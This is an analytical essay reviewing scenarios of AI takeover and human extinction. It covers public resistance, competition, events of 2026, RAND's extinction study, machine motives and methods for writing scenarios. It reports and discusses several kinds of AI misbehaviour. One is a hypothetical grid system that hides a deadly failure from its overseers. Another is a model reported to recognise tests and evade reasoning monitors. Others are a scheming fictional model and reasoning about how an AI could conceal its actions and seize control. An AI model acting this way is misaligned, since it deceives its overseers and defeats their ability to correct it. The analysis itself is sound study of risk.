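Authors usually say most about the machines and least about the public, yet each plot fails if people respond strongly and early enough. In the Sable story, people make an enormous effort, but they devote every available chip to running a smaller version of Sable, which designs their treatments. Christiano expects populist movements for reform but thinks they will be badly directed.

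He explained in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP why a late response would fail. Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, almost everyone doing anything in the world is an AI that doesn't want people to undo the change. People would have to act earlier, when stopping is still easy but the danger is in dispute.

### Jedlička's critique

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would be so passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that the two slow scenarios, by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh, contain only feedback that makes the risk worse. He argues that there would also be feedback that reduces it, as when job losses lead to protests, the protests to new laws, and the laws to slower automation.

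He thinks conflict is missing. AI may divide society into "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs, and the two groups could fight over what happens next. He thinks collective action is missing too. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

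Finally, Jedlička says, the scenarios ignore how people interpret events. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, people who expect AI to surpass them may act long before it does, and may even prevent it from doing so. He calls the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development the "social singularity". He adds that this need not happen everywhere at once, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

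Jedlička is right that the stories told by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues are too smooth. Both mention resistance mainly to explain why it won't be enough, and neither follows a strike or a political movement through to see what it achieves. But part of the charge is exaggerated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the path to collapse zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues devote a section to the objection that institutions might keep one another in check.

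His historical examples don't support a happy ending, however. He accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen its targets. A realistic story would include more fighting, but people might still lose.

### When competition defeats resistance

The best reply to Jedlička is that people will resist, but competition will defeat them. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who give in to the pressure to automate to displace those who resist it. Christiano writes that some states may "really put on the brakes" but will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. In the version of Critch's story with the adaptable banks, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen theirs too, or cease to matter. Governments eventually find that they can't shut the firms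 down without a civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them, who correspond to Jedlička's loyalists.

An appeal to competition is more convincing the further restraint would leave a country behind. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size, and the cautious one grows by 3% a year. If the other grows by 5%, its economy is 47% larger after twenty years. The cautious country can tolerate that gap, and its voters have several elections to reconsider. If AI lets the other country grow by 30% a year, its economy is more than three times as large after five years, and the cautious country may be unable to defend itself. These growth rates are invented, but an author who relies on competition should choose some and defend them.

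The argument is also much weaker if countries act together. If all of them accept the same limit and can check that the others keep to it, none falls behind by obeying. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies use their growing wealth to turn governments and public opinion against such limits. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether governments can agree on a limit before companies, or countries that go ahead without one, become too powerful to be bound by it.

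*Memetic Capture* (2026) suggests another reason why people may not resist. People judge changes in their culture by values they learned from it. If AI gradually reshapes those values, people may come to want what they are getting and never feel they have lost anything. This is a good answer to the claim that people will reinterpret their situation and rebel. It is much less persuasive about jobs, because people who can't pay the rent know something is wrong. It would also be hard to test, since both contented people and people who had lost control without noticing would say they were happy.

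### What people did in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026). OpenAI acted on a warning sign, which Galvanic failed to do, so the case counts against the assumption that companies always ignore such signs.

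In November, however, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), quotes the company's finding that this model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares warn of companies that keep trying cleverer ideas until the warning signs disappear. When a model can recognise tests, its makers have more trouble telling whether they have fixed a problem or only stopped seeing it.

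Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Dario Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) and said that no incident had prompted it. This counts against Christiano's suggestion that people might be unable to respond without a clear warning shot. But AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which fits the argument that a single company can't slow things down much.

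The estimate doesn't account for what Anthropic does with the six weeks. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, also on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, says extra time can matter, but only if humanity uses it to change course. If Anthropic finds a way to make its models much harder to steal, for example, the delay will be worth more than three days.

The US government went further than either company. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the United States now licenses such models in practice, although a June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. The regulators in Critch's story, by contrast, are helpless,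 but they become so only after people depend on the automated firms for their basic needs. In June 2026 people could do without two models for nineteen days. A ban on sales also wouldn't have affected the copy of Sable running in secret.

International limits remain mostly proposals. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate". The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). British Prime Minister Andy Burnham then called for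 nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

Jedlička can cite these calls as evidence that people act on what they expect from AI before it arrives. Defenders of the competition argument can respond that an agreement without the United States and China leaves the main competitors free to keep competing.

The scenarios assume that people respond weakly or late. So far, the evidence from 2026 fits a weak response much better than a late one. Companies and governments acted before any great disaster, but their strongest measures lasted only weeks and the widest agreement was not binding. This falls short of a social singularity, which would have to redirect the development of AI. The record is also short and comes from a period when people could still switch the systems off, so it gives little guidance on what they would do after a serious accident.

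### Adding resistance to the grid story

A common mistake is to have people protest in one sentence and give up in the next. The following version of the electricity grid example illustrates how to avoid this. The system seeks reward, and the ministry scores it on a monthly blackout report.

> The system runs the grid well for two years, and the ministry closes the school that trains control-room engineers. In the third winter the system cuts off a hospital and leaves the failure out of its report. Eleven patients die. The engineers strike, the opposition wins an election by promising a human at every switch, and for four years people run the grid again. Electricity costs a fifth more than it does across the border, and two steelworks move there. The next government brings the system back and keeps the engineers, but lets them approve its decisions a thousand at a time.

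Here people respond strongly and succeed for a while, and the story gives a reason why their success doesn't last, which a critic can now dispute. Voters who remember the hospital may be happy to pay a fifth more. The neighbouring country may have its own accident and pass the same law, and then the steelworks would gain nothing by moving. The engineers may refuse to approve decisions they haven't read.

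To show that people could lose control of the grid, an author needs only one believable course of events in which all these defences fail. To show that they *probably* would, the author has to explain why governments usually care more about the steelworks than the hospital. An author who can't explain this should consider a scenario in which the engineers stay in charge.

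## Getting from loss of control to extinction

Suppose the engineers give up and nobody can overrule the system that runs the electricity grid. So far it has killed eleven hospital patients, and more than eight billion people are still alive. To end the story in extinction, an author has to explain what happens to all of them, including people in other countries and people who have never had mains electricity.

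Many scenarios don't explain how loss of control would lead to extinction. Kasirzadeh's, for instance, ends in war, but wars leave survivors. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list what else an author has to show: the AI has harmful effects in the real world, those effects spread, and attempts to stop them fail. Even a catastrophe for the whole of civilisation leads to extinction only if survival and recovery fail too. Each step needs its own evidence, because people live in many places and in different circumstances, and some may adapt.

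### The RAND study

Sceptics made one of the few detailed attempts to fill this gap. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, led its 2025 study of extinction risk and summarised it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for an AI to kill them all with any tool it might have. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

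Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. The team concluded that even if an AI launched every one, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

The team considered engineered pathogens a plausible extinction threat, but its numbers show that extinction is much harder to cause than catastrophe. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The disease would have to kill about 99.99995% of people to leave fewer than 4,000. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, and the AI would have to reach them too.

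Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. The team found that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave nowhere on Earth for humans to live. The AI would have to organise production on that scale without international monitors stopping it.

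None of this could happen by accident, according to Vermeer. The AI would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people, because it would still have survivors to deal with after society collapsed

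The team's hypothesis is almost impossible to refute, since no story about the future is conclusive. Still, three sceptics looked for ways to kill everyone and found two that they couldn't rule out. That is a good answer to the claim that extinction is physically impossible, but it doesn't show that extinction is likely.

Vermeer also argues against shutting down AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits. The physical analysis can't settle that question, which depends on how likely extinction is and how much risk people should accept. His other recommendations are to reduce nuclear weapons, limit potent greenhouse gases and improve surveillance for pandemics. These are easier to agree with because they would be useful with or without a hostile AI.

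### Control first, killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on such dangers, replied that RAND had tested the wrong thing. People who seize power rarely do it by killing everyone they want to rule. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The Observatory calculates that Germany took control of the country by killing about 0.01% of its inhabitants. An AI that had taken control of the world in a similar way could then kill everyone by any means, over any length of time.

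The 0.01% figure leaves out more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the fighting, but including them would raise it only to about 0.04%. A more serious problem with the example is that people surrender because they expect to live. If the conqueror then sets out to kill everyone, the people who surrendered have nothing to lose by fighting.

The occupation that followed the surrender supports the Observatory in one respect. Because the occupiers controlled the country, they were able to murder about three-quarters of its Jews over the next five years. But they relied on local officials, police and railways. An AI that relies on human helpers can likewise kill a great many people, but it can't kill the helpers until it meets the last of RAND's four requirements, the ability to manage without them.

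The Observatory is right that unlimited time changes the problem. An isolated village might outlast a pandemic, but an AI with secure control could keep looking for the village for centuries. The AI would have to stay in control all that time, whereas Germany held the Netherlands for five years, and anyone building such a scenario has to explain why people never regain any control.

The Observatory also asked why a superintelligence should limit itself to the three threats that RAND examined. It needn't, but nobody can check an undescribed method. RAND has made a good case that killing everyone in one campaign would be extremely hard, and the Observatory has made an equally good case that an AI wouldn't have to do that to win. However, the Observatory hasn't shown that an AI that had won would want to kill anyone.

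### Sorting the stories by intent

Andrew Critch, who described the production web, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to answer people who hear about extinction and ask "But how?" They use a decision tree to sort the possibilities, first by whether anybody intended to kill and, if so, by whether the intention belonged to a state, an institution, individuals or the AI itself. They tell a story for each of the five resulting categories.

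| Who intends to kill | What happens | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over the economy, and solar panels replace farms | Most of the remaining people starve or die of other side effects |
| A state | Automated border defences answer one another until there is a world war | Almost everyone dies |
| An institution | A robotics company at war with governments releases pathogens | Most people die |
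| Individuals | Terrorists use simulated worlds to rehearse an attack | Most or all people die |
| An AI | Two AI systems win a war and build an economy that doesn't need people | They use the survivors as material and fuel |

Critch and Tsimerman claim that these categories are exhaustive. This is hard to fault as a way of sorting killings, because either somebody intended to kill or nobody did, and the list of possible culprits is broad. But they define omnicide as the killing of "all or almost all" humans, and only the story about the AI's own intentions clearly leaves nobody alive. The paper mostly does not explain how the last survivors would die.

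They also leave out extinction through falling birth rates, and apologise in case that is a mistake. The omission matters for any slow scenario. If each generation were half the size of the one before, a population of 8.2 billion would die out in 33 generations, or about a thousand years, without anyone being killed. So preventing all five kinds of omnicide is necessary for human survival, as they say, but not sufficient.

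Their question about intent is also less clear than it looks. In the story where nobody intends the outcome, the machines deliberately kill violent protesters "as pests". A footnote borrows the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which deaths count as intentional if they result from an intent to kill somebody else. The famine in the story has a separate cause, so the story can still be classed as unintended. But if the protesters had been about to save the farms, killing them would have caused the famine, and the story would have to be reclassified as intentional.

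A story that fits several categories goes into the first one, and the AI's own intent is the last category. A war in which a government and its AI both want people dead therefore counts as killing by a state. Anyone who used the tree to count how often AI is to blame would undercount.

### Why a machine would kill everyone

Resources and safety are useful for many goals, but it doesn't follow that killing everyone is. Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would have several reasons to kill them.

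One reason an AI might kill people is to eliminate a threat. People who built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a serious rival. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to get rid of people than to watch them forever. In a comment under the essay, Paul Christiano agrees that a weak AI might kill many people to win a conflict, but he thinks a very powerful one could make itself almost perfectly safe from humanity using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

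If Christiano is right, a machine only slightly stronger than people has the strongest reason to kill them but is also the least able to kill them all. A scenario that relies on this motive must include a period when people are still enough of a threat for the machine to want them dead but are already too weak to stop it from killing them. Sable causes its pandemic while people could still build a competitor, but it also still needs human workers, and nine-tenths of humanity survive.

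An AI might also wipe out humanity to get resources. Soares quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else", and adds that living things are full of energy. He estimates from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere would release about ten times as much energy as one could collect there from a day's sunlight. On that estimate, an AI could spare all life and get the same energy from about ten days of sunlight, so the energy in living things is a weak reason to destroy them. The AI's use for sunlight is a stronger reason, because it would want the sunlight permanently, and the Earth would freeze if it surrounded the sun with collectors.

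Christiano finds it more plausible that people would die as a side effect of industry. Machines that expanded their factories as fast as possible would wreck the climate. This scenario avoids two of RAND's obstacles. The AI doesn't need the objective of causing extinction, and an isolated community is no safer than a city if the whole planet becomes uninhabitable.

John Clark Levin doubts that people would die so passively. He expects a takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because people would fight back. Fighting back would give the machines the motive that Soares describes, since people who sabotage factories are a threat.

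Christiano's best guess at why humanity might die after a takeover is conflict between AI systems. Expanding a few days sooner gains almost nothing for AI systems as a whole, but it may decide which of them wins, so a competing system might not slow down to protect humans.

### What it would cost to spare people

Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping people alive would probably delay the machines' industrial expansion by less than a month. The machines would then lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, and even less if they moved people into a shelter and used the rest of the Earth. Christiano puts the gain from killing everyone at between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and many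 other causes that do nothing for their own survival.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky answers a simpler version of this argument, that a superintelligence will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. A planet of radius *r* at a distance *d* from the sun receives π*r*²/(4π*d*²), or (*r*/2*d*)², of the sun's light. The Earth has a radius of 6,400 kilometres and is 150 million kilometres from the sun, so its share is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Yudkowsky applies the same fraction to the $170 billion fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault and gets $77. Arnault could give any stranger $77 without noticing, but the fact that he can afford to doesn't mean he will.

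He is right that an AI wouldn't have a reason to keep people alive just because doing so takes few resources. But if it takes only a billionth of all resources, even a very slight preference for keeping people alive would be enough. Christiano complains that Soares's essay doesn't discuss whether an AI would have such a preference. Soares replies that he was writing only about an AI that doesn't care at all, and admits that this argument can't by itself show that everyone will probably die.

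Yudkowsky argues that an unambitious AI with no use for all that sunlight would only delay the danger. If OpenAI's system escaped into the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that persist with hard problems, so somebody would eventually build a more ambitious one.

### Whether people could pay their way

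Even an indifferent machine might keep people alive if they were useful to it. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, compares a superintelligence with a ruler who could rob his subjects but does better by taxing them. Suppose that people mine zinc, and that an AI too strong to punish or escape wants as much of it as possible. It can take everything this year and gain *S*, but people will then have little reason to mine, and it will get only *s* in each later year. Or it can take a moderate *T* every year. It prefers to tax if

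*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

where *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to next year compared with this one. If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 5, it taxes people as long as *δ* is at least 0.74.

Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be very patient, and so to behave like a "rational autocrat". On his account, the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that people can neither punish nor escape. He therefore warns against making AIs short-sighted, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure.

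The model's weak point is that its AI can't replace the miners. Patience protects people only if the AI has no better use for their land. Suppose it could spend 50 this year on machines that would bring in 40 a year from then on, but only if they took over the land people live on. The AI would gain an extra 10 a year, which repays the cost if *δ* is above 0.83. An AI with a *δ* of 0.8 would therefore keep taxing people, while a more patient one with a *δ* of 0.9 would get rid of them.

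Thompson gives a reason why human work might stay valuable. Even if the AI were better at mining, its time might be worth more on something else. This is David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which Yudkowsky illustrates with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns for both countries and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, the hours fall to 25 and 45. Both countries gain, even though Freedonia is faster at making both goods.

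The arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes that both countries will go on existing. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many were sent to glue factories because their work no longer paid for their hay. Trade would protect people only if they could use their share of land and sunlight to produce more of what the AI wanted than the AI could produce with the same resources. Yudkowsky thinks that would be rather odd, and he is surely right about a true superintelligence. Trade gives people better protection earlier, while machines still depend on human work.

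### Whether slight concern would be enough

If people produce less than it takes to keep them alive, their survival depends on whether the machine cares about them. Soares and Yudkowsky don't expect it to. Their two central points, given in the *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little.

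Christiano thinks they are far too confident, because an AI's preferences will probably form in a messy way and there are many ways it could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it. He adds that it might also slightly dislike people. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that a misaligned AI in control would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares about them a little or because others, such as aliens, might reward it for doing so. But he describes three cases in which a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay matters a lot to it, it might be in a race with other AIs, or it might never get round to something it cares about so little.

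After adding the other ways people might die, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25% and the expected share of people who die at about half. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more optimistic about survival. It considers it likely that people will permanently lose power but survive and live well on an amount of matter and computing that is tiny by the machines' standards.

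Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI would have to care about humans in exactly the right way ("Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?", *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). An AI with some humanlike values doesn't have all of ours at a low weight, because its preferences affect one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might similarly edit them. Even if it wanted "free people getting what they want", it might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might also hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them.

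This is a strong argument against expecting a good future from slight concern, but a much weaker one for extinction, because in several of their examples, such as the one where the values of the 2020s are frozen, people are still alive, however badly off. Soares concedes much of this in his replies to Christiano, where he says he isn't highly confident in ruling out a small future for humanity on an asteroid or in an alien zoo. He also says he wouldn't count it as survival if the AI replaced people with an improved copy. An author who agrees with him about this should tell the reader, because readers may picture something else when they hear that everyone dies.

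On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI would kill everyone. But in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might just save the friend's life. That is a reasonable way to give a warning, but anyone judging a scenario still has to ask how likely survival is.

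### The last few thousand

The grid story can now continue past the point at which people lose control. This version has many systems and no intent to kill.

> Systems like the ministry's run the power grids of forty countries, and machines build and repair the lines. Automated factories outbid households for electricity and farmers for land. Food becomes scarce, people riot, and those who can still afford children have fewer of them. After 150 years, a few thousand people are left, living by fishing on islands where it was never worth building a factory.

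Nothing in the story causes the islanders to die, so adding "and soon they were gone too" would be unsupported. RAND's team thought that a few thousand people could revive the species. The usual motives for machines to kill people don't apply to the islanders without further argument, because people with fishing boats don't threaten the machines and their land is worth very little.

The side effects of industry are the most promising explanation for extinction, since the factories could keep growing until the sea was too hot for fish. But a shelter for a few thousand people would use almost none of the systems' resources. If even one of the forty systems still counts the islanders as customers, it might build a shelter, so the author has to explain why none of them builds one. An ending in which the people survive on their islands would be easier to defend, and it would still be an existential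 catastrophe if they could never recover.

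## Writing the story and watching its effect on readers

The last few thousand people in the grid story survive on their islands because nothing in the plot kills them. An author who had decided on extinction in advance would probably have added a plague to kill them. The way people write a scenario affects what happens in it, so several groups have looked for methods that keep writers from choosing events to fit a predetermined ending.

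### One year at a time

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021. He described 2022, then described 2023 as if everything he had written about 2022 had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He thought that most authors start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas nobody arranges real events to entertain readers or prove a point.

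Writing a scenario in chronological order makes an author think about consequences that the plot doesn't need. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo recalled reaching the point where everyone talks to chatbots and realising that people would ask the chatbots how they felt. Companies might then train the chatbots to give dull official answers, and customers might demand more personality. He said he wouldn't have thought of any of this without going year by year.

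The method would change the grid story too. Suppose the system has just cut off the hospital and hidden the failure from the ministry. An author aiming for extinction now needs a bigger power cut, but an author writing only the following year has to ask what the hospitals would do. They would probably start publishing their own records of power cuts, which would make it harder for the system to hide a failure and move the plot away from extinction.

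Writing forwards lets a bad guess about one year affect all the later ones, and it produces only one path. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tries instead to cover the whole range of possibilities. The centre's researchers listed 25 factors that might affect important decisions, chose nine that seemed fairly independent of one another, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster, and another is whether at least 20 countries will sign a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

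Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The researchers threw out sets that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten typical futures. The four rules they list would leave 210 of the 512. This method is good for finding futures nobody would have thought to write about, but someone still has to work out how one event leads to another.

Under one of the four rules, the researchers dropped futures in which anyone can download very powerful models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. They didn't think such futures were unlikely, but they considered misuse more relevant to policymakers. That choice is reasonable in a planning exercise, but it can mislead readers, who can't tell how common disasters would be by counting them among the ten futures.

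### Critics and players

In AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), participants wrote short histories of the future, asked for comments on their realism and revised them, repeating the process until the objections subsided. At a workshop in June 2021, the organisers suggested questions a critic might ask, such as whether the US government would do something at that point in the story. They wanted to find out, among other things, whether abstract claims about extinction had any plausible concrete form.

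Many extinction stories need someone to ask about the government. But critics can also stop objecting because they have run out of time or because they share the author's assumptions. People who spend a Friday writing about the future of AI probably share more assumptions than they notice.

The *AI 2027* team used criticism on a larger scale. At the end of December 2024, more than 100 people commented on a draft, including congressional staff and researchers from Washington think tanks. They could correct mistakes only where somebody knew the answer. Kokotajlo told Sun that when his team asked how American politics would develop, no one could say, so they made Vice President Vance the winner of the 2028 election as a best guess. He thought that in an earlier draft SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety, had also become law, but the real bill never did.

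Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues also played war games, in which people take the parts of governments, companies and AI systems and decide what to do. *AI 2027* reports more than a dozen such exercises with hundreds of participants. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time and stopped to play when they reached the strangest parts of 2027. In one game, somebody suggested using superhuman AI to build a reliable lie detector. The United States and China could then check each other's compliance with a treaty by questioning each other's leaders every day. The president also used the device to test people's loyalty, and the results led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo said his team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors at all.

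Games are good at producing such surprises because the author doesn't control the other players. It is harder to say what they show about the real world. Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025) studied Intelligence Rising, a strategy game in which teams representing countries and AI companies compete to develop advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that companies usually start racing each other, and that they stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that think they are losing sometimes attack whoever is ahead.

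This fits the argument that competition will outweigh caution. But players risk nothing by being reckless, and the designers decide who takes part. If the teams represent only governments and companies, nobody plays a trade union that could call a strike. Petr Jedlička complained that written scenarios leave out protest, and a game with these teams would probably leave it out too.

Somebody also has to play the machine, as the AI researcher Steven Adler did in a game run by the *AI 2027* team, in which each half-hour round stood for a few months. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, he points out that he isn't a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than a real one's would be. Beating him is therefore weak evidence that people could control such a machine. If they lose even to Adler, that is stronger evidence that they couldn't, although real governments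 would have thousands of advisers and more than half an hour to decide.

### What a good story needs

Kokotajlo told Sun that most fiction is dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality. He said *AI 2027* is different because its content was his team's best guess. But the team asked Scott Alexander to rewrite the text several times to make it more engaging. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander jokingly compares his part in the publicity to that of a Hollywood actor who appears beside an aid expert to discuss a famine.

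Making a scenario readable is fine, but readers, and perhaps its writers, may mistake what suits the story for what the evidence supports. Reading *AI 2027* as science fiction is more useful than using the label as an insult, as people who apply it usually do. A reader can then look for places where the forecast also suits the plot.

One such place is the villain, Agent-4, a model that plots against its makers. It is the most important character in a scenario that has hardly any others apart from two countries, their leading AI companies and the other AIs. A single schemer is much easier to follow than ten thousand purchasing systems that gradually stop serving anybody. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* quotes a humanities scholar who says that the wonderful stories in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest risk. If authors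 prefer plots with a villain, a reader who has seen ten scenarios may believe that takeover by one machine is the most likely route to disaster simply because it is the easiest to write.

The turning point also seems too clear-cut to be realistic. After someone leaks the news that Agent-4 is misaligned, the scenario splits according to whether the company, OpenBrain, slows down. Paul Christiano, by contrast, thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In autumn 2026, OpenAI shelved one model and then released another, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it had chosen caution. Readers who expect a single dramatic decision may not notice a series of small ones.

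Finally, a story needs an ending that the reader can't predict. There would be little suspense if nobody could align a superintelligence, because there would be nothing left to decide once OpenBrain had built one, or if anybody could, because there would be no danger. *AI 2027* assumes something in between, and in its happier ending OpenBrain uses its lead over China to build Safer-4, a superintelligence that does what it should. This may be what its authors believe, but people seriously defend the other two views as well, and those are harder to turn into a suspenseful story.

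According to Sun, other critics object that the scenario hides how much influence people have and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. Kokotajlo replies that it is one branch of a tree, and that events are extremely unlikely to happen exactly as described. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, the research institute Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, says that nobody associated with the scenario is even 95% sure of transformative AI within twenty years. It still predicts a backlash, because most people aren't used to reading predictions.

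Kokotajlo wants other people, especially optimists, to write more branches. His team held a contest and received about 15 entries, most of them poor. In one, everything is normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacks its way out of a data centre and takes over. In another, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves peacefully to global government. Both stories are flawed because their writers started with an ending in mind and left out how other people would react.

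### What imagining does to judgement

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either that Jimmy Carter had won or that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than the others did. In another experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but didn't change how many wins they predicted. Having some students also explain the event they had imagined made no further difference.

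Carter did win, but the students who had imagined him winning knew no more about the election than those who had imagined him losing. Carroll's explanation was that people judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it.

A review by Koehler, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), found the same pattern across many experiments and explained it differently. To imagine or explain something, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. Meanwhile, they look for different information, interpret the evidence differently and neglect the alternatives. Koehler concluded that any task requiring people to treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it.

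That conclusion is uncomfortable for anyone who writes scenarios, because Kokotajlo's method is to assume that one's own guesses have come true. An author who does this for months is likely to be affected more than a reader who spends an hour on the result. The method helps prevent the author from shaping the plot to reach a chosen ending, but it may make the author too sure of the plot.

Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe a study in which people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why a later event, such as the patient's suicide, might have happened. They knew the event was hypothetical but still judged it more likely afterwards. The effect can also last. In another experiment, people who had explained a theory about society were still more confident in it a week later.

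Hirt and Markman also tested a remedy by having some participants explain one possible outcome and others explain two. Those who explained two gave less biased judgements, even when the second outcome wasn't the opposite of the first, apparently because explaining it reminded them that other outcomes were still possible. How well the remedy worked depended on how plausible the second outcome seemed.

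This is a good reason to give a scenario two endings, if readers can believe both. But in both endings of *AI 2027*, somebody builds a superintelligence within a few years. A reader who compares them may become less sure that everyone dies, but no less sure that superintelligence is close. To correct for that, the reader would need a third ending in which progress stalls.

These experiments mostly concern ordinary events, such as an election between two candidates, which are very different from the end of humanity. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* is a little more relevant because it studies an unlikely event, a coincidental DNA match. In two experiments, mock jurors read about a murder defendant whose DNA matched a sample and who said the match was a coincidence. They took the claim more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. So the effect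 isn't limited to events that were fairly likely to begin with.

None of this shows that extinction stories make people overestimate the risk. Someone who has never pictured extinction may start with too low an estimate, and a story could bring it closer to the truth. But the increase comes from the act of imagining, so the worry a reader gains from a scenario isn't evidence that the risk is higher. Writing out a different ending before settling on an estimate would be a precaution that takes little effort.

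### Extinction in the headlines

People who worry about the present effects of AI complain instead that talk of extinction distracts the public from those effects. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that called such talk "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks.

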